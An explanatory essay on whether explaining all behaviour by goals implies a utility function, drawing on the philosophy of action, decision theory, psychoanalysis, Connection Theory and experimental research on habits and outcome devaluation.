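# Goal-Directed Explanations of Behaviour and Whether a Person Has a Utility Function

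## What does it mean to explain all behaviour by goals?

A goal-directed explanation explains a behaviour or mental process by the outcome it is for. People often explain behaviour this way, for example by saying that someone went to the kitchen for a glass of water or raised his voice to win an argument. Some theories of mind extend this to everything a person does, including slips and idle habits. Decision theorists, who study how choices fit with beliefs and desires, use a mathematical object called a utility function, which would put all of a person's goals in a single ranking. Whether explaining all behaviour by goals implies that a person has a utility function depends a good deal on what "reason" and "preference" mean.

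Suppose Ruth comes home at six intending to go for a run, but sits down with her phone and reads the news until dark. A friend rings and asks how the running is going, and she snaps at him. Later she puts on music and taps her foot while thinking about something else. We can easily propose a goal for each act. She meant to run in order to get fit. She read the news to stay informed, or to put off the run. She snapped to make her friend drop the subject, and she tapped to keep time or to let off tension.

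The ease of explaining an act by a goal is weak evidence that the person had that goal. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, argues that people automatically read purposes into habitual and emotion-driven acts, including their own. One of his examples is a person who has ground beans and made coffee every morning for years, so that the sight of the kitchen now sets off the routine. If asked, the person will say they wanted coffee and knew the beans needed grinding, but Carruthers holds that no such goal, conscious or unconscious, was active that morning. Habits like this become noticeable when they misfire, as when someone goes into the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to fetch nail scissors, switches on the light, and ends up brushing their teeth.

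The toothbrush example shows that a routine can run without its usual goal. It doesn't show that the goal is missing on mornings when the routine runs at the right time, so the claim about the coffee needs more support. But here it is enough that people would supply the goal whether or not it had guided the act. Experiments on simple movements offer some support for this. *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited* (2025) starts from a known tendency to see ambiguous movements as coming from within the person. Participants watched a finger attached to a pulling device and tended to see more intention in the movement when the finger's posture already suited the movement's end point.

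### Agent's reasons, functions and causes

"There is a reason she did that" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that Ruth had a reason. An agent's reason is a consideration the person acts on, such as the thought that a run will help her sleep. The usual analysis comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1963 described such a reason as a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry might also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. That desire and belief would make sense of the trip just as well, but they may have played no part in it. Davidson concluded that the pair that explains the trip is the one that caused it. Other philosophers deny that the explanation is causal, but they too must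 explain how a reason Larry could have acted on differs from the reason he did act on.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's reason for acting is a mental state, such as a belief, or what the person believes. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, but as he sees it, his reason is her infidelity, not his belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) reports that most philosophers now agree with Othello's view. On either view, a person can act for a reason without being aware of it. A vain man may choose one shop over another because it has a mirror, without consciously thinking about it.

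A different claim is that some mechanism in Ruth has a function, meaning that evolution or learning shaped it to do a certain job. Perhaps anger exists to make other people back off. If so, her snapping had a purpose even if she didn't want her friend to back off. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) contrasts explanations by history, which he associates with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, with Davidson's explanations by beliefs and desires. He argues that both are needed, because people do some purposive things without being aware of any reason for them and do others because they are aware of a reason.

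Last, the speaker may only mean that something brought the act about. Ruth snapped because she had slept badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) lists explanations like this one, along with blood sugar, testosterone and the contagious laughter of other people. They cite no aim of anybody's. They also need not compete with an explanation that does: poor sleep may be why a small wish to change the subject came out as a snap. (On Davidson's view an agent's reason is itself a cause, so a "mere" cause here is one that is neither the agent's reason nor the exercise of a function.)

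Explaining Ruth's behaviour by her aims is different from explaining it by her bad night, and only the first bears on what she values. This holds even if *Explaining Reasons* is right, as it may be, that the word "reason" has a single basic meaning, "explanation why".

Suppose music set off Ruth's foot-tapping, and suppose, for the sake of the example, that people tap because of a mechanism that evolved to help them move in time with each other. Then "there is a reason Ruth is tapping her foot" is true if "reason" means the cause or the function. It looks false if it means Ruth's own reason, because her mind is elsewhere and she isn't acting on any consideration. In *The Will*, O'Shaughnessy describes a "stray impulse to tap a left foot" that is fulfilled while the mind is absorbed in other matters. He calls such acts "sub-intentional". Pears explains in *The Will and the Body* that the person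 acts from a desire to do just this, but without awareness at the time and so without intending it.

On that account Ruth does have a desire, which is half of Davidson's pair, so the case is not entirely clear-cut. But she seems to have no thought about what the tapping is good for. If the friend were in the room and she tapped to annoy him, the movement might be exactly the same, but the claim about her own reason would be true. The absent-minded tapping is not a mere spasm either. The New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)* points out that it is reasonable to ask someone to stop tapping a foot but unreasonable to ask them to suppress a convulsion.

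### Preferences and utility functions

A list of a person's goals leaves out what she will give up for what. The standard notion for describing these trade-offs is preference, a ranking of one option over another. Theorists disagree about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), earlier economists mostly took pleasure as basic and said that a person prefers whatever yields more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should settle for the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to the mind. Most philosophers today treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices.

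A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In this modern sense, the numbers represent preferences, not amounts of pleasure. Suppose Ruth is thinking about a holiday and likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). An ordinal utility function represents only this order, so it could assign the three cities 3, 2 and 1, or equally 300, 2 and 1.

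Ordinal utilities are no use for judging gambles, because their averages are meaningless. For example, a coin toss between prizes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while a toss between prizes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But an ordinal scale only represents the order of the prizes, so we could change the 5 to a 10 without changing what the scale represents. The second toss would then average 5 and look better.

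A cardinal utility function also records how far apart the options are. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure these distances using lotteries. We can offer Ruth a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the lottery's expected utility, meaning the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Bangkok is exactly as good to her as the lottery, so its utility is also 3/4.

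This assumes that Ruth judges lotteries by their expected utility, and why should she? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with a theorem. It replaces the assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on her preferences:

- Completeness: given any two options, lotteries included, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if Bangkok is at least as good to her as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.
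- Continuity: for any three options in order, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. The 3/4 chance of Cardiff is such a lottery.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third thing does not reverse their order. If she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, she likes a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam at least as much as one between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

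How hard it is to satisfy completeness depends on what a preference is, which is disputed. If a preference is just a choice, Ruth satisfies completeness automatically, because she has to do something. If it is a judgement about how two options compare, she may not have one. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory is whether a person should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

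Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs a modest gain. Many people say they would never risk death for $10, but they would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note, despite the small risk of being killed.

People easily violate independence, even though it sounds harmless. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. One of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn, and people choose between $2,400 whatever happens and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many take the sure money. The prizes are then changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. The choice is now between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Only the tickets on which both options pay the same have changed, and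 under independence such tickets should make no difference. No assignment of utilities to the dollar prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility.

Ruth's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 changes the values for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff from 0, 3/4 and 1 to 1, 4 and 5, but the new numbers describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. On both scales, the utility gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. That ratio is a real feature of her preferences, while Bangkok's value of 4 depends on the choice of scale and zero point. Her numbers also can't be compared with another person's,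 because two people can have the same utility function even if one would love Cardiff and the other would merely dislike it less than the alternatives.

Everyday choices don't come with stated odds. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a related theorem for such choices. From a longer list of axioms, he derived both a utility function and a set of probabilities that represent the person's beliefs.

### From purposes to a utility function

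With these terms in place, the tempting line of thought from purposeful behaviour to a utility function looks like this:

1. Every mental process serves a reason.
2. One person's reasons fit together.
3. So the person has coherent values.
4. So a utility function can be ascribed to the person.

The opening premise must use "reason" in the same sense throughout the argument. If a reason is only a cause, the premise is easy to grant, but a cause such as a bad night's sleep has no aim that could fit or clash with other aims. If a reason is a function, the aims belong to mechanisms, and the argument must connect what Ruth's anger is for to what Ruth wants. If a reason is an agent's reason, it is already connected to Ruth's values, but the premise must then hold even for absent-minded foot movements.

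Reasons can fit together only by some standard. Davidson wrote that when someone acts for a reason there was, from that person's point of view, "something to be said for the action". Ruth had a reason to run that evening and a reason to stay on the sofa. For her reasons to fit together, they must also determine how much each consideration counts against the others, and these weights must be the same whichever comparison she makes. Anyone making the argument must also say whether a person's reasons have to fit together only at a given moment or across the years as well.

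"Coherent values" in the third step means preferences that are at least complete and transitive. Ruth's reasons therefore have to yield a ranking of every pair of options under discussion, with no loops. For a finite set of options, that is enough for an ordinal utility function. A cardinal one also requires continuity, independence, and preferences over a huge number of lotteries, most of which nobody will ever offer her. "Ascribed" in the fourth step also needs a definition. The function might only summarise what Ruth chooses, or it might describe something in her that produces the choices. The difference matters because, with no limits on how the options are described, any behaviour fits some utility function.

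Each step can fail even if the others hold. Ruth might tap her foot for no reason and still have orderly preferences about everything she thinks over. She might have a reason for every act but always follow whichever desire is strongest at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* notes that people who do this can violate the axioms, so that no consistent utility function matches their choices. Her reasons might never conflict but still not settle some comparisons, like the one between literacy and long life, which would leave her ranking incomplete. Or her ranking might be complete and free of cycles, but she might choose as many people do in Allais's draw. She would then have an ordinal utility function over her options, including lotteries, but no function whose expected value she maximises.

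## Does every mental process serve a reason?

The claim that every mental process serves a reason covers much more than action, including forgetting a name, dreading a meeting and coming to believe that it will rain. Philosophers have mostly argued about the narrower claim that people always act for a reason of their own when they act intentionally. If the narrower claim is false, the wider one is false too, at least where "reason" means an agent's reason.

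### Acting for what seems good

Davidson's analysis makes the narrower claim easy to defend. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), describes a person's reason as a desire and a belief. The desire can be any favourable attitude towards acts of some kind, from a moral principle to "the most passing fancy", and the belief is that this act is of that kind. When people say they did something "for no reason", Davidson takes them to mean that they had no reason beyond wanting to do it. So a woman who crosses her legs on purpose has a reason, because she wants to cross them.

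A reason of this kind may reveal little about what a person values. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing, even as he gives in. A reason also explains an act only under some descriptions. In another of his examples, Davidson flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same act, but his wish for light is a reason for the first description and not the second.

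An older and stronger thesis, called the guise of the good, is that people act intentionally only because they see some good in what they do. Raz (2008) sets out the case for it in *On the Guise of the Good*. Someone who acts intentionally knows what they are doing, and their beliefs about the act lead them to do it and guide them until it is finished. Someone who watches their own arm jerk may also know what they are doing, but their beliefs don't cause or guide the movement. Raz takes this role of belief in intentional action to suggest that the person approves of the act in some respect, and to approve of something is to see value in it.

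The thesis allows for people who act out of spite, or who do what they think is the worse of two things. It only requires them to see some value in the act. Raz describes a miner who votes to keep his colliery open though he is sure it will close: "No hope. Just principles." The miner may deny that his vote does any good, but he thinks a principle requires it, which counts as a kind of value in Raz's broad sense. A harder case is a grown man in the bath who announces that he is a fish and slaps the water. He is baffled when asked what was good about that. Raz still credits him with believing there was something good in it, partly because there is an obvious candidate (it was fun) and partly because nothing else explains what he did.

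### Doodling and kicking doors

Some acts have no obvious reason. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. But she notes that the question still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason", just as you can be asked how much money is in your pocket when you have none. A person doodling during a phone call can therefore be acting intentionally without a reason.

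Davidson would say that the doodler wanted to doodle. Alvarez, in *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* (2008), replies that wanting to do something is not normally one's reason for doing it. If someone sells her car to save money, her reason is that the sale will save her money, which is also her reason for wanting to sell. If she does something only because she feels like it, her wanting explains the act but isn't a consideration in favour of it. Alvarez grants that whether to call doodling "intentional" is largely a matter of definition. The same is true of calling a bare urge a "reason", and doing so preserves the universal claim by weakening it.

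The guise of the good can't be saved in this way, because it requires the person to see something good in the act. Raz, a leading defender of the thesis, accepts that people don't always act for what seems good to them. He considers people who run a hand through their hair while talking or idly scratch the surface of a table. They barely attend to what they are doing and do it for no purpose, and he rejects the suggestion that they have reasons too trivial to mention. He therefore restricts the thesis to actions done with an intention that a person could also have while not acting on it, like the intention to fly to New York next week. He still accepts exceptions, such as a woman who puts on a dress and takes it off again under post-hypnotic suggestion, and he thinks a theory of action should have them.

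Emotional acts are more of a problem, because nobody can dismiss them as minor fidgets. In "Arational Actions" (1991), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse discusses acts like jumping for joy, rumpling a child's hair out of tenderness, and kicking a door in anger. According to Bennett's *Expressive Actions* (2016), she argues that these acts are intentional, since the person is in control of them, and that they needn't be irrational. But she thinks the person doesn't do them because of anything that seems to count in favour of doing them. A football fan jumps out of joy, not to bring something about, and for Hursthouse the joy is a complete explanation. She allows that a parent may sometimes rumple a child's hair to show love, but says this is not the usual case.

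Michael Smith defends the view, named after David Hume, that a desire and a belief explain every action. On this view, the fan jumps because he wants to jump and believes that moving his legs in a certain way is jumping. This has the form of a Davidsonian reason, but it doesn't explain why he wanted to jump. Smith calls the explanation "distinctly unsatisfying" and adds that the fan wanted to jump because he was overjoyed. Peter Goldie, who also defends a version of the Humean view, thinks the link between an emotion and what people do out of it may be "primitively intelligible", so that no further reason explains it.

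With those additions, the Humeans are quite close to Hursthouse. Both explain the jump by joy, but they disagree about whether a desire to jump comes between the joy and the jump. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, argue that belief-desire pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient for causing emotional actions. An actor who kicks a door on cue illustrates why they aren't sufficient. He wants to kick it and knows how, but he isn't angry, so the pair alone can't make a kick an angry one. Smith can accept that, since he has already added the emotion. The claim that the pair isn't necessary is more damaging. To answer it, a Humean needs evidence of the desire other than the kick itself.

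Scarantino and Nielsen divide Hursthouse's cases into two groups. Some are ordinary means to an end after all. Others resemble what animal behaviour researchers call displacement, in which an animal with thwarted or conflicting motives does something that seems irrelevant, as when fighting cocks stop to peck at the ground. This is plausible, but to apply it we need a way to tell which group a given kick belongs to.

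Bennett argues that many emotional acts have reasons of a kind that Hursthouse overlooked. He thinks such acts do "justice" to a situation and that people perform them for their own sake, not usually to let off steam or to tell others how they feel. His main example is the decision he and his brothers made to carry their grandfather's coffin. They did it partly because of custom and their mother's wishes, but he thinks they also did it to honour their grandfather in a way that fitted the loss.

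That seems right about the coffin, which the brothers discussed beforehand. It is less clear that someone who kicks a door is trying to do justice to anything. In *The Problem of Expressive Action* (2021), Bennett discusses Achilles, who drags Hector's body around the walls of Troy in grief for Patroclus. Kovach and de Lancey explain such acts by an "affect program", a package of bodily changes and stereotyped actions that certain triggers set off automatically, bypassing reasoning. Bennett objects that we can imagine seeing the dragging as the thing to do, so Achilles was probably responding to something he took to be a reason for it. But as with Carruthers's morning coffee, being able to make sense of an act doesn't tell us what produced it. Bennett would need evidence that Achilles would have acted differently if he had thought the act expressed his grief poorly. Bennett doesn't claim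 that his account covers everything people do out of emotion, and he excludes blushing and sweating.

### Slips and symptoms

Psychologists and therapists have made bolder claims than the philosophers, usually by appealing to reasons the person is unaware of. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901), Sigmund Freud argued that many slips of the tongue and lapses of memory have hidden motives. In a famous example, a young man tries to quote a line of Virgil, "Exoriare aliquis nostris ex ossibus ultor" ("May someone arise from my bones as an avenger"), and leaves out "aliquis" ("someone"). Freud asks him to say whatever the missing word brings to mind. The man thinks of "liquid", then of a saint's blood that liquefies on a certain day each year, and finally of his fear that a woman he knows has missed her period. Freud concludes that this fear made the man forget the word.

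Sebastiano Timpanaro, an Italian scholar of classical texts, gave a more ordinary explanation in *The Freudian Slip* (1974). Copyists and people quoting from memory tend to drop words that are unusual or unnecessary to the meaning. "Aliquis" is both, and a German speaker would find the construction especially odd. Timpanaro also pointed out that the other words in the line would have led to the same worry. If the young man had forgotten "exoriare" ("arise"), he could have gone straight from that word to the idea of birth. If every word in the line leads to the pregnancy, the link from "aliquis" is no evidence that the pregnancy made him forget that word.

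The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made a more general objection in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). Even if the young man was worried and free association brought the worry to light, it doesn't follow that the worry caused the slip. He presumably had the same worry while he remembered the other words. To show that the worry was the cause, Freud would have needed to compare how often people with and without such worries make slips.

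Michael Motley and Bernard Baars later ran an experiment rather like this. They had men read pairs of words quickly under conditions that encourage people to swap the first sounds. Men who expected an electric shock made more slips that produced phrases about electricity, and men with an attractive experimenter made more that produced phrases about sex. So what is on a person's mind can affect which slips they make. But fear of a shock can cause a man to say "bad shock" by mistake without the slip serving any purpose of his, conscious or unconscious.

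Coherence therapy, which Bruce Ecker and Laurel Hulley developed in the 1990s, applies a similar idea to psychological symptoms. On their view, a person keeps producing a symptom because something they have unconsciously learned implies that they need it. One of Ecker's clients was good at his job but full of self-doubt. In therapy he put into words a conviction that if he ever felt confident, he would be like his overbearing father and people would hate him. His self-doubt protected him from that. He then saw a colleague make a confident suggestion that everyone welcomed. The therapist helped him consider this memory alongside the old conviction, which then stopped feeling true to him.

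This is better evidence than a chain of associations, because the symptom disappeared when the belief did. But the client might also have improved because he had a sympathetic listener, or because he found a story about himself that made sense. It would help to know whether people improve as much when a therapist leads them to a different but equally moving belief. Ecker and Hulley also don't claim that all symptoms come from unconscious beliefs. Depression caused by an underactive thyroid, for example, can be explained without one.

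### Connection Theory

Connection Theory, which Geoff Anders developed in 2008, implies that nearly every mental process serves a reason. Anders later founded Leverage Research, an institute that used the theory in its studies of the mind and describes it as "a theory of human belief and action" (Leverage Research, 2023). According to the theory, everyone has a few basic goals, or "intrinsic goods", such as social acceptance or world peace, and always acts in the way that, given their beliefs, best secures them. The theory also says that people always believe they will get these goods. They revise their other beliefs sensibly in response to evidence, except where a revision would make them give up hope of an intrinsic good, so even their irrational beliefs serve a purpose.

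To apply the theory, a researcher draws a chart that links a person's actions to their intrinsic goods. Anders charted himself and a friend, and derived 60 predictions of the form "if this person does such-and-such, they will change in this way". He tested 22 of them and counted 16 as successes, five as too hard to judge, and one as a failure, which he attributed to a mistake in the chart.

One of the successes concerned a habit like Ruth's. For at least two years before January 2009, Anders had spent one to three hours a day reading news sites when he meant to be doing something else. He predicted from his chart that he would stop if he found another way to learn about the world, as long as the change didn't disturb how he got his other intrinsic goods. He made the change and stopped. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on the web forum LessWrong pressed him for a bold prediction that had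 come true, Anders offered this one, but granted that willpower might also explain it.

The episode gives some support to the idea that Anders read the news to stay informed. It is a single case, and he was the theorist, the subject and the judge, but he said in advance what would happen if the reading lost its point. The episode gives much less support to Connection Theory. PJ Eby, commenting on LessWrong, argued that Anders had mainly shown that "more detailed models of a specific human" predict better than a generic model of people. Any good therapist would have asked what Anders got out of reading the news. Someone who spends many hours asking a friend about their goals will probably make some good predictions about them, whether or not people always believe that their goals will be met.

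That last rule looks false. Yudkowsky recalled, with some doubt about his memory, objecting to Anders that mothers can believe their children have cancer. A defender could answer that such a mother expects the child to recover, or that her intrinsic good is to be a loving parent, which she can still be. Leverage's main researcher on the theory was similarly flexible in explaining why people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The researcher suggested that they donate mostly for social acceptance, which barely increases with the number of birds. This may well be true, but if people had paid far more for the larger number, a defender could have listed the welfare of birds among their intrinsic goods.

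The same researcher wrote that neither he nor Anders thought the theory "literally true". He valued it as a guide to mapping people's beliefs and actions in detail. That is a sensible use, but it means giving up the claim that everything a person believes and does serves their intrinsic goods. We can learn little about Ruth's foot-tapping from a rough rule that is often useful, because her foot-tapping may be an exception.

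Leverage Research's later *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) reports stronger results. It lists a revised set of rules, including the rule that people always believe their basic goals will be achieved, and reports that years of work turned up no violations. This is less impressive than it sounds because researchers first decided which behaviour to count as "actions", and then repeatedly asked of each action, "What is good about that?" Someone who answers that question will name a goal even if no goal produced the action. Leverage Research also reports that some of its researchers could read other people's beliefs at a distance, which should lower our confidence in its checks. The revised rules are also incomplete, since they don't explain when emotions occur and treat sensations as mostly following no rules.

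### Functions and by-products

A defender of the universal claim could say that every mental process has a function, rather than that it serves one of the agent's reasons. This fits emotional acts rather well. If the function of anger is to make other people back off, kicking a door may be the same response occurring when nobody else is around.

But evolution also produces things that have no function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. The best-known warning against overlooking this is Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (1979). When builders set a dome on rounded arches, they leave tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill the spandrels so beautifully that a visitor might think the architect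 built the arches to make room for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists reason like this visitor. When one explanation of a trait's function fails, they look for another, and rarely consider that the trait may be a by-product.

Daniel Dennett and others replied that builders could have filled those corners in several ways, so the shape of the surfaces was partly a choice. This is a fair point about churches, but it doesn't show that every trait has a function, and few biologists believe that every trait does. Even Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, leading proponents of explaining the mind by adaptations, expect it to contain by-products and random noise. The patch of colour that people see after staring at a bright lamp is probably a by-product of the way the eye adjusts to light. Displacement may be another by-product. When two motives block each other, an animal might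 peck at the ground just because nothing is suppressing the pecking.

Even if every mental process had a function, that function might serve nothing the person values. A taste for sugar presumably helped our ancestors find energy when food was scarce. A man with diabetes may wish he could lose that taste, and he isn't mistaken about his own values. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, which is different from what he cares about. Bennett makes a related point about Mitchell Green's theory that emotional expressions evolved as signals. The theory may explain why people cover their faces in shame, but it doesn't identify anything the ashamed person saw as a reason to do so.

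We therefore can't infer a person's values from a list of functions. A function can still matter to someone. If Ruth learns that her temper makes people leave her alone, she may start to use it for that. She then has a reason of her own, but she has it because she wants to be left alone, not because of how temper evolved.

### What would count against the claim?

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that every mental process serves a reason, and the after-image of a lamp looks like one. Defenders usually respond by narrowing the claim, for instance to actions or to symptoms that come from learning. This is fine if they say beforehand what the claim covers. If they exclude each process only after nobody can find a reason for it, no evidence could count against the claim, and it can't be used to predict whether the next process will serve a reason.

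Raz credits the man in the bath with a reason because a likely one is available and nothing else explains the behaviour better. This suggests a reasonable standard for the remaining cases. It counts against hidden reasons where a more ordinary explanation works, as one does for "aliquis". There should also be evidence for the reason besides the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

The most useful evidence comes from changing the goal and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Anders did this informally with the news, and psychologists have done it more carefully in experiments on habit. Theories like Connection Theory could also be tested in another way, though nobody seems to have done so. Two people could chart the same person independently, and a third could draw up an equally detailed chart that ignores the theory. If the first two charts disagreed, or the third predicted the person's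 behaviour just as well, that would count against the theory's account of why the person acts.

If Ruth taps her foot to calm herself, she should tap less when she is already calm, and soothe herself in some other way when she has to keep her foot still. If she taps just as much when she is calm and does nothing else when she can't tap, we should conclude that she wasn't tapping for that reason. Someone could then suggest that she taps to stay alert, and test that too. But if they insist after each failed test that she must have some other goal, nothing Ruth does could show that they are wrong.

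## Are habits goal-directed?

Habits are a difficult case for the claim that people always act for a reason of their own, because people often keep a habit after the reason for it has gone. Ruth might still carry a used teabag to the corner where her kitchen bin used to be, weeks after she moved it. Psychologists disagree about whether she does this to pursue some goal. They usually test this by removing the reason for an action and seeing whether it continues.

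### The outcome-devaluation test

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard version of this test with rats in the early 1980s. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever and makes the pellets worthless to it, by letting it eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, and counts how often the rat presses it.

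No pellets arrive in the last stage, because otherwise the rat could learn from scratch that pressing leads to something unpleasant. It can only use what it already knows, which is that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unappealing. A rat that puts these together should press less than a rat whose food is still attractive. If the first rat presses just as much, the current value of the pellets doesn't seem to be guiding it. Psychologists then conclude that the lever or the cage triggers the movement directly, and they call the movement a habit.

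Adams and Dickinson found that rats with moderate training pressed the lever less once the food was worthless, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. The extensively trained rats had seen the lever produce food many more times, so ignorance of what it did is unlikely to explain why they kept pressing.

The test is better at detecting goals than at ruling them out. De Houwer (2019) points out in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* that if an action stops when its outcome loses value, we can be fairly confident that the outcome was its goal. If the action continues, it may be a habit, but the experimenter may also have failed to make the outcome worthless, tested too few subjects to see a change, or devalued the wrong goal.

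### The dispute over hidden goals

Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, think that no behaviour is purposeless. They argue that habits respond to changes in value, but more slowly, because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. When a habit long outlives its original goal, they think it probably now serves a different one. They explain slips as conflicts between goals. If someone sets out for the shops but drives their usual route instead, the familiar situation has activated the usual goal, which has overridden the intention to shop.

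*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) argues that when people repeat a rewarded action in a stable setting, they form an association between the setting and the action. The setting then brings the action to mind without relying on a goal, though people can stop themselves if they have the time and motivation. On this view, a habit can still be useful. Someone who always fastens their seatbelt is safer for it, even if they don't think about safety, consciously or unconsciously, when they reach for the belt.

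Wood and colleagues object to the goal view mainly because a defender can always suggest another goal, as with Ruth's foot-tapping. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that Wood and colleagues dismiss goal-directed explanations too easily.

In one of the experiments they disagree about, David Neal and others gave people fresh or stale popcorn at a cinema. People who didn't usually eat popcorn at the cinema ate less of it when it was stale, but people with a strong habit ate it anyway, while reporting that they disliked it. De Houwer suggests that the habitual eaters may have wanted a complete cinema experience, which for them includes popcorn. Wood and colleagues answer that the habitual eaters should then have reported liking the popcorn more. This isn't convincing, because someone can want popcorn as part of an evening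 out and still think it tastes awful.

Neal's team also served popcorn in a darkened meeting room while people watched music videos, and there the regulars ate less of the stale popcorn too. Wood and colleagues attribute this to the missing cinema cues. But a meeting room also offers no cinema experience to complete, so De Houwer's explanation fits equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need an independent measure of whether the regulars wanted that experience. De Houwer thinks researchers should conclude that the behaviour is habitual if further studies don't support the alternative goal.

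De Houwer and others had already found evidence of a goal behind apparent habits in one widely used task, in which people press keys to produce pictures of fruit, some of them worth points. Players often keep pressing for a fruit after it loses its value, which looks like a habit, but they changed their key presses when the experimenters changed the value of the points themselves. Wood and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that players were slower on the items designed to produce habits, as if they had to suppress an old response before giving the new one. De Houwer and colleagues call this reanalysis misleading and say that a more detailed one supports the goal account. The slower items may also have been harder for other reasons, and Wood and colleagues admit that the task wasn't an ideal test, since everyone had practised every item extensively.

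An experiment with carrots is harder for the hidden-goal view to explain. Hungry participants learned to choose carrots whenever an abstract image appeared. When they later chose between carrots and M&Ms, those with a lot of training chose carrots more often if the image was present. An abstract image is unlikely to change what anyone wants to eat. But participants might have taken it as an instruction to choose carrots, and those who wanted to do the task properly would then have had a reason to follow it.

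Wood and colleagues also cite a study of students who transferred to a new university. Students with a strong exercise habit kept it up whatever their intentions if they could exercise in a similar place, such as an indoor track. If the setting had changed, only those who firmly intended to exercise continued. Brain damage provides similar evidence. Parkinson's disease can impair people's ability to learn a task gradually through practice while leaving them able to learn it deliberately, and amnesia can do the reverse. These findings make it hard to believe that habits are just goal pursuit with less attention, although they don't show which process led someone to eat a particular handful of popcorn.

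### Trying to create habits in people

If habits form through repetition, researchers should be able to produce them in the laboratory, as Adams and Dickinson did with rats. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and others seemed to have done so with people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, over either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

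De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to show that longer training produces stronger habits, but extra practice never made people less responsive to a change in the value of an outcome. In one experiment, 74 students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students that this wrist was now safe, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for it. A second experiment replaced the shocks with loud noises, a third used a task with rewards, and the last two repeated Tricomi's design. Perhaps 33 repetitions are too few to form a habit, but that can't explain why repeating Tricomi's design didn't reproduce her result.

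Two more teams later repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found no effect of training. But most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after a single day of training. Both teams concluded that the task created habits so quickly that one day was enough.

In July 2026, *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues) offered the simpler explanation that many of these participants still wanted the snack. They knew nobody would make them eat it right away, so they could have been saving it for later, or pressing because they were bored. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. After training, they told participants that one of the two would now cost them money.

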